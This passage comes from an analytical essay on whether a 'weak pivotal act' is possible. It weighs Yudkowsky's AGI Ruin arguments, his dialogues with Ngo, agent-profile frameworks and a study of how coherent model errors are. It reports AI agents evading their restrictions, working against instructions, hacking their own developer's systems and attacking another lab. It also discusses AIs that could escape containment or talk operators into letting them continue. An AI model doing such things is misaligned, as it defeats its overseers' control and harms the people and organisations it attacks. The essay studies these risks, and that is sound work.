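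Ngo also argued that the first systems above human level may be far from the ideal agent in Yudkowsky's theory. People pursue their goals inconsistently, and the way they pursue them depends heavily on the culture they grew up in. A system slightly smarter than people might be only slightly more consistent. Yudkowsky replied that this inconsistency already starts to lessen near the top of the human range. His example was John von Neumann, who did brilliant work in several sciences, had opinions about politics and helped develop the theory of utility, which describes how an ideal agent weighs its choices.

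Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, then refused a million-dollar prize and withdrew from public life. He is only one man, so his case is not much evidence that a system can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Yudkowsky gave Ngo a better reply, arguing that a pivotal act needs an engineer noticeably better than any human, so systems able to perform one would be well past the level Ngo had in mind.

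Ngo saw a warning in Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Hanson about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it. AI then advanced a long way without this, mainly because developers used more computing power. Yudkowsky said his old argument had been correct about its subject, but other things had happened first. Ngo answered that any argument from consequentialism to extinction needs the further premise that nothing else will happen to make it less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed that people should state such a premise openly, but asked why anyone should expect the surprise to come in that place.

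Ngo also wanted to know what the theory of utility had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky predicted that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. He also predicted that a large network trained to solve many new problems would weigh how much it values each outcome against how likely that outcome is, and divide its limited resources accordingly. Ngo wanted predictions that people had already tested, and Yudkowsky said there were only two major examples of general optimization to test them on, natural selection and humans.

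Ngo was right to ask, because it is easy to overestimate how well a theory fits facts that everyone already knew. But OpenAI's long-running model has since behaved much like the person in Yudkowsky's example, in that it kept looking for ways around its restrictions. This doesn't show that every strength is connected to every other.

### Why tools may become agents

Even if training could produce a brilliant system without agency, competition might favour one with agency. The writer Gwern Branwen made the classic case for this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argues that agents will beat tool AIs, by which he means systems that supply information and leave all the actions to people.

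An agent has an economic advantage over a tool because it can act as soon as it has an answer, while someone has to read a tool's answer and act on it. Choosing actions also makes a system better at thinking, since an agent can decide which data to study, how long to work on a question, when to look something up and which experiment to run. Even a customer who wants only answers may therefore do better with an agent.

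The economic reason is only about competition, but the other reason is also partly about training, because it implies that agency makes a system more capable. Later developments fit both reasons. Reasoning models now work longer on some questions than on others, and Anthropic found that programmers let its agent do more without approval as they gained experience.

Gwern's argument doesn't show that a tool can't do a particular job. A weak pivotal act would have to succeed only once, so whether a tool is good enough depends on how much slower it is than an agent and how much time its owner has. Suppose an agent could finish the necessary research in two months and a tool would need a year. A lab with a two-year lead could use the tool, but a three-month lead would be too short. Yudkowsky's best case gives the leaders a margin between those two leads. Scientist AI would have the same problem,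 since its designers give up agency on purpose.

### Profiles instead of a single scale

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score AI agents from 0 to 5 on four separate dimensions. Autonomy is the ability to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to affect the environment. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple aim to generating and balancing many subgoals. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can handle.

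Efficacy depends on where an agent acts as well as on how much it can change there. An agent with an intermediate impact scores 2 if it acts in a simulation, 3 if people have to carry out its suggestions, and 4 if it acts directly on the physical world. Yudkowsky would probably question the gap between 3 and 4, because he thinks a person who retypes a DNA sequence adds little safety.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
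|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four systems but is less general than either language model. Efficacy and goal complexity rise together across the four, but the scores are judgments and the systems were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show a general trend.

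Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "autonomy" in nearly the same sense as this report, and their generality dimension closely matches domain breadth. Goal complexity overlaps with task horizon, and they suggest estimating it from how long the tasks take people. It also includes balancing several aims, which is partly a matter of capability. Efficacy resembles the way Yudkowsky's list of dangerous systems pairs a skill with a channel of access.

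Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme doesn't measure optimization power. It doesn't measure the objective horizon either, since a goal that scores high on complexity may concern only the next hour. Agency has no scale of its own because they treat it as the combination of all four dimensions. The scheme measures capability only in part. AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in the world, yet it has the lowest score on three of the four dimensions. That is reasonable for a regulator who wants to know where a system could do harm. Someone looking for a weak pivotal act would also need to know how good the system is at its one task, because they want great skill at that task and low scores elsewhere.

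Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless, among other conditions, a system's efficacy is wholly contained. They would let weakness on one dimension make up for strength on another, which works only if the two remain independent. They also warn that adding to a system can change its profile. Better reasoning may raise both autonomy and goal complexity, and memory lets an agent pursue goals that take persistence. A single addition can therefore change a system on several dimensions at once, even without deep patterns. Developers can undo this kind of coupling by removing the addition.

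### Four systems on six dimensions

The next table rates four systems on the six dimensions used here. AlphaProof is Google DeepMind's theorem prover, and the last column describes a typical software agent built on one of the best language models of late 2026. The ratings are rough and depend on how people normally use each system.

| Dimension | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaProof | GPT-3 | Frontier agent, late 2026 |
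|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | High in one subject: it predicts protein structures very well | High in one subject: it helped solve four of six olympiad problems | Moderate: it writes fluently but often reasons badly | High: such models prove new theorems and break into computers |
| Optimization power | Low at run time: it calculates an answer without a wide search | High: it searches through many possible proof steps | Low: nobody can run it at a greater search depth | High: more computation lets it try more approaches |
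| Domain breadth | Very low: it knows only proteins | Low: it works only on formal mathematics | High: it learned from text on a vast range of subjects | High: it handles science, software and conversation |
| Agency | Very low: it predicts the same structure whatever follows | Low: it picks steps that lead to a proof, but pursues nothing outside mathematics | Low: it continues text without steadily pursuing an outcome | High on assigned tasks: it works around obstacles, sometimes against instructions |
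| Planning horizon | Short: each prediction is a separate job | Medium: its problems take strong students hours, and it aims only at a proof | Short: it loses the thread of a long text | Long for tasks and coherence, since it can do many hours of human work; unknown for objectives |
| Autonomy | Low: it returns a prediction and stops | High during a search: nobody approves the steps | Low: it answers a prompt and stops | Varies: some users approve each action and others let it run unattended |

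Some existing systems are strong in one respect and weak in another. AlphaFold 2 is capable without being broad or agentic. AlphaProof combines powerful search with narrow knowledge, and GPT-3 has broad knowledge but little agency.

The frontier agent is strong on nearly every dimension. Training coupling and competitive coupling would each lead to this, but it would also happen if developers set out to build an agent that could do everything. Developers did have that aim, so the agent's range of strengths doesn't show how hard it would have been to leave one out.

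Evidence from these systems can't settle the question for machines able to carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky agreed that AIs could outperform people at quite a few tasks without being able to search generally enough even to attempt a takeover. Soares expected a "phase shift" once AIs could make much deeper and more laser-like plans. Observing systems below that threshold wouldn't reveal whether the shift will happen, so the fact that it hasn't happened yet is no reason to expect it.

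A more specific reason not to extrapolate from the narrow systems is that AlphaFold 2 had a library of solved structures and AlphaProof had a proof-checker, which let each become excellent at one thing without learning much about anything else. Nobody has a library of successful pivotal acts or a program that can check a new one. An act would be a better candidate if a similar library or checker existed for its hard part.

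### Whether mistakes point in one direction

If stronger systems become more laser-like, their mistakes might become more consistent too, as they pursue the wrong target with increasing skill. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether this is happening. They ran each model at least 30 times on most questions and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

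Bias is the part of a model's error that is the same every time, and variance is the part that changes from one run to the next. The researchers' main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. They fixed software and answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. On one question about disconnection, chosen because its answers varied unusually widely, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options in almost every sample.

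Errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. This wasn't only because harder questions take longer, since the researchers also compared attempts at the same question and found that the longer half of a model's attempts were about as accurate as the shorter half but considerably more incoherent.

As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions but tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy, and the Llama 3 family didn't follow it on the general-knowledge test.

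The paper also reports an experiment in which small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, were trained to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got bigger, bias fell much faster than variance, which means they learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The paper also describes an older survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The ones that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent, but the survey measured people's impressions, not behaviour.

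Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, a system could be highly capable without pursuing goals consistently, and training would couple the two traits less tightly than Yudkowsky thinks.

But the measure counts any rare failure as incoherent. Suppose a model passes a software test with probability *p*. Its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. A model that sabotaged the test in 5 per cent of runs, always for the same hidden purpose, would score 0.95. Some of the trend with size may have a similar cause, because a model that improves from always wrong to sometimes right will make less consistent errors. This effect can't easily explain the difference between longer and shorter attempts, since their accuracy was similar.

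The researchers also point out that they don't explain what causes the incoherence, and that they couldn't measure hidden goals because they needed tasks with known right answers. They believe that the training objectives in their tasks matched what people wanted. Yudkowsky is most concerned about the case where the objectives don't match. In that case, the researchers worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error would shrink.

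The models also date from 2025. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together in 2026, they misbehaved in a common direction. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it wasn't a random failure that goes away when someone runs the model again.

The experiments are less relevant to the laser comparison than the word "incoherent" suggests. They measure whether separate runs agree, while Soares was talking about the parts of one plan. Separate attempts can differ in method and still share the same aim. Soares's claim was also about plans that succeed, and error-incoherence describes only how models fail.

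The two accounts are compatible in one respect. Hägele and colleagues expect random errors to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. In one test they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. They note that this is impractical for actions in the world, because people usually can't reset the world and try again. The same problem would apply to a pivotal act, so a system reliable enough to carry one out would need other ways to notice its errors and correct them. These would make its plan laser-like in Soares's sense.

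## Whether the argument against weak pivotal acts conflates the meanings

Yudkowsky's denial of weak pivotal acts is a single paragraph of *AGI Ruin* that doesn't mention coupling. He argues from how much power it takes to stop every other AI project to how dangerous an AI with that power would be. The inference is simple if "power" means the same thing throughout. If it means influence over the world at the start and a dangerous kind of mind at the end, he also has to show that the two go together.

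### The argument in premises

Most of his reasoning is in items 5 to 9 and item 11 of the essay. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Power: stopping every other AI project takes great power over the world.
2. Thinking: people can't do it now, so the AI must do thinking that they can't.
3. Danger: a system that can do such thinking is not passively safe.
4. Therefore, no weak pivotal act exists.

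The power premise comes from items 5 and 6. A lab that builds only a weak system does not stop its rivals from building a stronger one. In MIRI's edition, success therefore means getting an AI to safely perform one very large task that is strong enough to "flip the gameboard".

In item 7, Yudkowsky supports the thinking premise by pointing out that the people who want to stop the race face opponents of roughly their own ability. Item 11 adds that endless practice at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, so an AI has to apply what it learns from cheaper and safer problems to very different ones.

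Items 8 and 9 support the danger premise. Item 8 is the claim about red and blue cars, and in item 9 Yudkowsky concludes that even the builders of a safe system would have to run something capable of killing everybody.

People don't usually hold this view because of a formal proof. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* responds to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked for an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion. It describes the real grounds for the view as many lines of evidence that each shift the odds. A gap between two premises therefore shows where Yudkowsky needs more support, but doesn't refute him.

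A person can also accept the conclusion without supporting a pivotal act. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quotes item 7 and says he believes it is correct, but he opposes plans for one lab to act alone.

### Six versions of the claim

Replacing "weak" with each of its six meanings is one way to check whether the argument conflates them. For example, "no weak pivotal act exists" might become "no pivotal act is possible with an AI that is safe because it has little agency". The argument supports that version if the power and thinking premises show that the AI needs a lot of agency, and a lot of agency is enough to make an AI dangerous.

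| Meaning of "weak" | Do the power and thinking premises require strength here? | Is strength here enough to make an AI dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | Yes, at whatever part of the act people can't do | Only in some subjects, such as designing nanomachines that someone will build |
| Low optimization power | Probably, because a plan that nobody has found is likely to be rare | No; a program can search very hard for formal proofs without endangering anyone |
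| Narrow domain | Only if the part people can't do spans several subjects | No; GPT-3 knew about many subjects but wasn't very capable |
| Low agency | Not without a further argument | No; AlphaGo pursues a win as hard as it can |
| Short planning horizon | Perhaps for the whole act, but people could do the long-term planning | No; a thermostat can keep to its target for decades |
| Low autonomy | Not while the AI is only designing something | No; a spam filter works unattended |

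The power and thinking premises are mainly about capability. They imply that an AI must produce some result that people can't, but not that it must want anything, know about people or plan years ahead. The danger premise usually requires more than capability, because an AI that is brilliant at chemistry can't deceive people if it doesn't know they exist, and has no reason to try if it has no goals.

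The argument therefore needs the further premise that a system capable of the necessary thinking will also have enough breadth, agency or foresight to be dangerous. Yudkowsky defended this premise, training coupling, in his dialogue with Ngo.

The important exception is an AI that designs nanomachines for its operators to build, because a bad design could kill everyone whatever the AI wanted or knew. Yudkowsky notes in item 6 that an AI able to burn all GPUs would have permission to build nanotechnology, so it would be working in a dangerous subject at a dangerous level. The danger premise holds for such an AI even if capability and agency aren't coupled, but it doesn't automatically hold for an AI that produces a proof or a forecast.

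"Conflation" is probably too strong a word for what Yudkowsky does, since he defends the link between powerful acts and dangerous minds at length elsewhere. But item 7 on its own makes that link look much more obvious than it is.

### From hard thinking to a dangerous system

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* gives a reason to expect the two to go together. Scientists must constantly choose which thoughts to pursue, because someone who follows every side issue can spend a lifetime getting nowhere. An AI scientist would therefore have to be strategic about its own thinking, and it would then be much harder to keep the AI from being strategic about the outside world.

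But a system can direct its own thinking without trying to influence the rest of the world. A good chess program spends most of its time on promising moves, but it doesn't try to affect anything beyond the board. The argument is more convincing for research that includes choosing experiments, because that requires planning events in the outside world.

In a later conversation in the same series, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed two pictures of scientific discovery. In the first, scientists deliberately choose hypotheses and tests to reach a goal. In the second, they rely on flashes of insight, which come from recognizing patterns and have little to do with what the insights will lead to. Yudkowsky said the first picture was true and the second was false. He argued that insights come to people who were looking in particular places, guided by an intuition trained on past successes and failures.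 He compared this to a watch, whose hands might seem to move independently to someone who can't see that one battery drives them both.

Ngo thought Yudkowsky was probably right about human scientists, but that this might be because evolution did so little to prepare them for science. Evolution prepared people much better for physical activities, so a coach can choose what a player practises while the player relies almost entirely on intuition for the rest. If an AI's research could work the same way, people could choose the goals and the AI could supply the insights.

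Yudkowsky didn't explain in the earlier conversation how designing nanomachines differs from predicting protein structures, but he partly explained it in the later one. He said that an inventor of nanotechnology would have to discard generalizations that had worked before, find new ways to represent its questions, and decide which questions to ask. AlphaFold lacks the machinery to invent new abstract concepts or do anything with them. He asked why something powerful enough to do all this wouldn't also notice that the world contains people, or notice itself.

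Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to keep finding cleverer ways to use narrow systems, perhaps by training one to produce the simulated data that another needs. Yudkowsky replied that developers with too few examples to train the original system also have too few to train one that generates more. This objection is good if the examples have to come from experiments, but weaker if they can be calculated from known rules, as when AlphaZero generated all its own games. Yudkowsky thought simulation would take an infeasible amount of computation in this case.

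In his first dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo had also suggested that a system could have just a little of the ability to reason about how to affect the world. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the underlying facilities a system needs to do it at all. He said that someone who went back to the sixteenth century and asked for a single mRNA vaccine would be asking for nearly as much as someone who wanted millions. This is true of vaccines, because even one dose would have required most of modern biology. But some abilities come in small amounts. For example, a child who can swim ten metres can't swim the English Channel, though both take the same basic skill.

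Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where narrow methods stop working. Ngo pointed out that people of low intelligence and people like Einstein have similar brains. If an AI without much general intelligence could do better research than people of low intelligence, it would be odd for its progress to stop just before Einstein's level. Yudkowsky suspected that narrow methods would stop working before they reached even the lower level, which Ngo called a strong prediction. Today's models prove new theorems, but this doesn't refute Yudkowsky, since he could say that they have general intelligence.

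He couldn't entirely rule out a skilful scientist that has 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, though he thought it very unlikely. Such a scientist would matter for item 7 because it might do the thinking that people can't do, without ever noticing people.

### The work and the way it gets done

Yudkowsky has a reply to the charge that he conflates different meanings of "weak". When Ngo tried to describe a planner that was safer because of how it planned, Yudkowsky told him "it's not the way you're doing the work that's dangerous", and that the danger was in the work itself. In his view, anything that can achieve a hard enough result is dangerous, however it works internally. Capability, agency and breadth would then just be different ways of describing whatever achieves the result.

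*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* counts a system as having "goals" if it steers towards outcomes at all. The system doesn't need a model of itself, a single stable goal, or a separate part that stores the goal, and it may output only text. It may even be several systems with people carrying messages between them, because those people may not understand what they are helping to bring about.

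This reply works well for an AI that carries out the whole act. But "the work" can mean either the act or the AI's share of it. The Three Gorges Dam project required moving more than a million people, but the engineers who calculated how much concrete the dam needed didn't do that part. Similarly, a pivotal act might force history into a narrow range of outcomes while the AI contributes only a calculation.

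Yudkowsky would answer that the AI would have to do the part that people couldn't, and that in every pivotal act he knows of, this is also the dangerous part. He may be right, but he can show it only by going through the acts one at a time.

Ngo objected instead that developers might be able to influence how a system did its work if it was just good enough to make plans and do research beyond human ability. He agreed that in the limit of advanced capabilities, nobody can say much about how a system does its work, so people have to reason from what the work is. Soares suspected a misunderstanding, because he didn't think Yudkowsky was making a claim about the limit. Ngo later explained that he hadn't taken it that way, but that Yudkowsky had seemed to be thinking of much more advanced AIs than Ngo was.

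One can state their disagreement with two thresholds. Let *N* be the ability that an act needs from an AI, and let *D* be the ability at which the AI becomes dangerous however it works. A weak act then requires

*N* < *D*

Both thresholds depend on the act, since the relevant ability might be chemistry for one act and mathematics for another. Yudkowsky thought *N* was above any human's ability, and said that otherwise he would be gathering the smartest people left alive to do the act directly. Ngo suspected *D* was higher than Yudkowsky thought and was unsure about *N*.

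If Yudkowsky's remark about the work means that *N* is at least as high as *D* for every pivotal act, it can't be used as evidence for item 7, because the two are the same claim. The remark is still useful because it puts the burden on anyone who proposes an act to say what the AI would contribute and why that contribution is harmless.

Even if there is a gap between *N* and *D*, people may not have long to use it. Yudkowsky expected less than five years to pass between AGI of roughly human ability and AGI that would destroy the world if someone turned it up. Ngo thought the first systems of roughly human ability would create great wealth and useful science, and that people would by then take the prospect of AGI much more seriously. This affects the thinking premise, which is about what people can do now, because weak AI might change the world enough that people could later stop the race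 themselves.

### An AI that could disrupt its own laboratory

Another argument for item 7 doesn't depend on how an AI thinks. A pivotal act has to disrupt the plans of every rival lab, and those labs will try to protect themselves. The lab behind the act has defences too, but if its AI can get past every other lab's, it can probably get past those as well, and could take full control of the computers it runs on.

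This argument has the advantage of linking capability to danger without assuming any agency. To show that a system isn't passively safe, one only has to show that it could cause a catastrophe. The argument is most convincing for hacking. OpenAI's agents had hacked OpenAI's internal systems before they attacked Hugging Face in 2026. The argument also works for persuasion, because an AI that could talk a rival's executives into stopping could presumably talk its own operators into letting it continue.

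The argument is less convincing if people supply an essential part of the act. An AI might design a weapon that could destroy any laboratory, including its own, but it couldn't use the weapon if only its operators were able to build one. Operators, unlike rival labs, can also cut off their AI's power and decide what information it receives. And some acts don't involve getting past anyone's defences. If an AI invented a better way for inspectors to check on data centres, the inspectors would still need governments to let them in.

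An AI could control a data centre without causing a catastrophe. To kill everyone, it would need further skills, such as those in Yudkowsky's list of dangerous cases, and some way to use them. The argument shows that many pivotal acts need an AI its lab couldn't reliably contain. This is a serious problem, but a smaller one than the problem claimed in item 7.

### Weakness or maintained design

Part of the dispute is about words. Yudkowsky denies in item 7 that anything able to stop all other AGIs is passively safe "in virtue of its weakness". Item 9 is about systems like the reactor core in his analogy, whose safety depends on a design that people maintain. It isn't obvious which item covers a highly capable AI with very little agency. Its builders may have worked hard to keep agency out, which seems to fit item 9, but it is safe because it lacks agency, and that seems like a kind of weakness,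 as in item 7.

A better test of whether a system's harmlessness has to be maintained is what would happen if its builders stopped paying attention. A copy of AlphaFold 2 left alone for ten years would have no more agency at the end than at the start. The effort that went into building a system can't settle the question, because a factory-made kitchen sponge is also a product of design and nobody has to maintain its harmlessness.

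An AI that can pursue outcomes but has been trained to stop thinking whenever it nears a dangerous topic is a different case. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* calls this kind of training extremely brittle. Topics are entangled in the real world and nobody knows how to specify which ones are dangerous, so the training might fail catastrophically or leave the system crippled. An AI that limits how hard it optimizes has a similar problem, because it would have to want to keep limiting itself.

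Low agency seems to count as weakness if the system never acquired the ability to pursue outcomes in the world, and as maintained design if it has the ability but something holds it back. To count as weakness, low agency must also be hard for other people to remove, so a planner that becomes an agent when someone adds one line of code doesn't qualify.

Yudkowsky's usage suggests a narrower meaning. In item 13 of MIRI's edition he writes of "passively-safe levels of capability", as if passive safety depended only on capability. If "weak" in item 7 means only low capability, then item 7 doesn't rule out a highly capable system without agency. Anyone who wants to rule it out has to rely on item 9 and on coupling.

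If "weak" covers any AI that permanently lacks some ability, item 7 does rule out a system like a vastly better AlphaFold, but it then becomes the much stronger claim that no such system could safely do the hard part of a pivotal act. Yudkowsky has said only that he doesn't expect one to do so by default, which isn't enough to justify "nothing like that exists".

### Four acts

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed four kinds of act that test the thinking premise. The table gives rough estimates of what each would require of an AI, followed by the two men's verdicts.

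| | Burning all GPUs | A proof that saves the world | Faster alignment research | Persuading or monitoring governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Nanoengineering far beyond any human's | Beyond human ability, but only at proofs | Research beyond human ability | Very high for persuasion, modest for monitoring |
| Optimization power | High, over designs that must work in the open world | High, over proofs that a computer can check | High, often without an automatic check | High for persuasion, low for monitoring |
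| Domain breadth | Chemistry, engineering and finding the GPUs | Formal mathematics | Mathematics, AI code and probably human psychology | People and politics, or chips and software |
| Agency | High in the released machines, possibly lower in their designer | Low outside mathematics | Disputed | High for a campaign of persuasion, low for monitoring |
| Planning horizon | Long, since the machines must finish the job | Long search, but no aim beyond the proof | Long, unless people divide up the work | Years, though people could do the planning |
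| Autonomy | High once someone releases the machines | Low, apart from the search | Low if people check every result | Low if people make the decisions |
| Yudkowsky's verdict | Powerful enough, but needlessly hard to align | Would switch to it at once, but knows of no such theorem | More dangerous than nanoengineering | Persuasion is too dangerous, and monitoring is infeasible or too weak |
| Ngo's verdict | Didn't propose it, and asked how it differs from protein folding | Thought an AI could do such proofs without goals in the real world | Likely to be possible before AIs are strongly superhuman at seeking power | Suggested both as possible acts, but was uncertain about the politics |

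The thinking premise is clearly true of burning all GPUs, since nobody knows how to build the nanomachines it would require. It is harder to say how much deep thought inventing them would take. In the later conversation about nanotechnology with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that people were able to build early engines without relying much on deep principles. Yudkowsky answered that steam engines didn't work until people had the mathematics of heat. Ngo accepted this, but he didn't need to, because Thomas Newcomen's engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, about fifty years before Joseph Black discovered latent heat and more than a century before thermodynamics. People can sometimes build working machines by tinkering before they have the theory, though this would be a dangerous way to develop machines that copy themselves.

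A world-saving proof is the clearest counterexample to the danger premise, since Yudkowsky granted that the AI proving the theorem might not need agency. He said he would be just as interested in an act that needed only supreme pattern recognition, though he added that he wouldn't know how to build the theorem-prover without killing everybody. AI has become much better at mathematics since then, but no one has found a theorem that would save the world. The proposal fails because of the power premise, and making the AI more or less agentic wouldn't change that.

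Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement about coupling matters most when the proposed act is speeding up alignment research. Soares asked whether the disagreement depended on whether systems able to carry out a pivotal act would, by default, use their outputs to optimize the future. Ngo thought it did for alignment research, but not necessarily for most other acts. Yudkowsky thought that anyone able to get an AI to do such dangerous work safely should use the same skill on an easier act first.

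Yudkowsky also conceded that building a friendly AI was the one thing he could think of that someone barely smarter than a human might do to change the situation. He rejected giving this job to an AI because an AI that people could trust with it would already have to be aligned. That objection would be decisive if people had to take the AI's results on trust, but they could get some use out of an AI they didn't trust if they could check most of its results. Nobody knows how much of alignment research is that easy to check. Even an alignment breakthrough wouldn't stop careless developers, so it might meet only Arbital's broader definition of a pivotal act.

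The premise about thinking is doubtful in the case of governments. When Yudkowsky objects that people could try monitoring, he already assumes that the AI would contribute too little to matter. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles partly because each could count the other's launchers by satellite. The satellites did none of the negotiating, but the agreement would have been much harder to reach without them. A narrow AI that could reliably tell what a data centre was training might help in the same way.

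Chips are easier to hide than missile silos, and people's hopes for monitoring them depend partly on which precedent they choose. In the later conversation, Ngo thought that a Yudkowsky living in the 1930s would have called the actual history of nuclear weapons "insanely optimistic". Yudkowsky replied "maybe" and agreed that it had gone surprisingly well, but said that nobody has an incentive to start a nuclear war. Ngo still expected AI to be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so much more useful.

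Yudkowsky also cited the treaty banning biological weapons as a failure. Carl Shulman, another participant, said the treaty had no verification provisions because the major powers didn't care much about these weapons, whereas verification had worked for nuclear and chemical ones. He imagined countries signing an unenforced statement of AI safety principles and then all building dangerous AGI anyway, which Yudkowsky found very plausible. This suggests that verification can work when governments want it to, and that getting them to want it is the harder problem.

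Persuasion might solve that problem. Yudkowsky worried about superhuman manipulation, but Ngo's suggestion also included demonstrations and proofs. An AI that talks a president into something she would otherwise reject is dangerous for the reasons Yudkowsky gives. An experiment that shows a model deceiving its developers could also change her mind, though it might not. Her advisers can have other people repeat the experiment, and the AI in it doesn't need any skill at persuasion.

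Yudkowsky has since put more hope in governments. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. This doesn't contradict item 7, because a halt that people achieve without AI isn't a weak pivotal act. MIRI's edition of *AGI Ruin* still ends the item with "There are no pivotal weak uses." But if people are close to achieving such a halt, they may need only a little help, which a safe AI might be able to provide.
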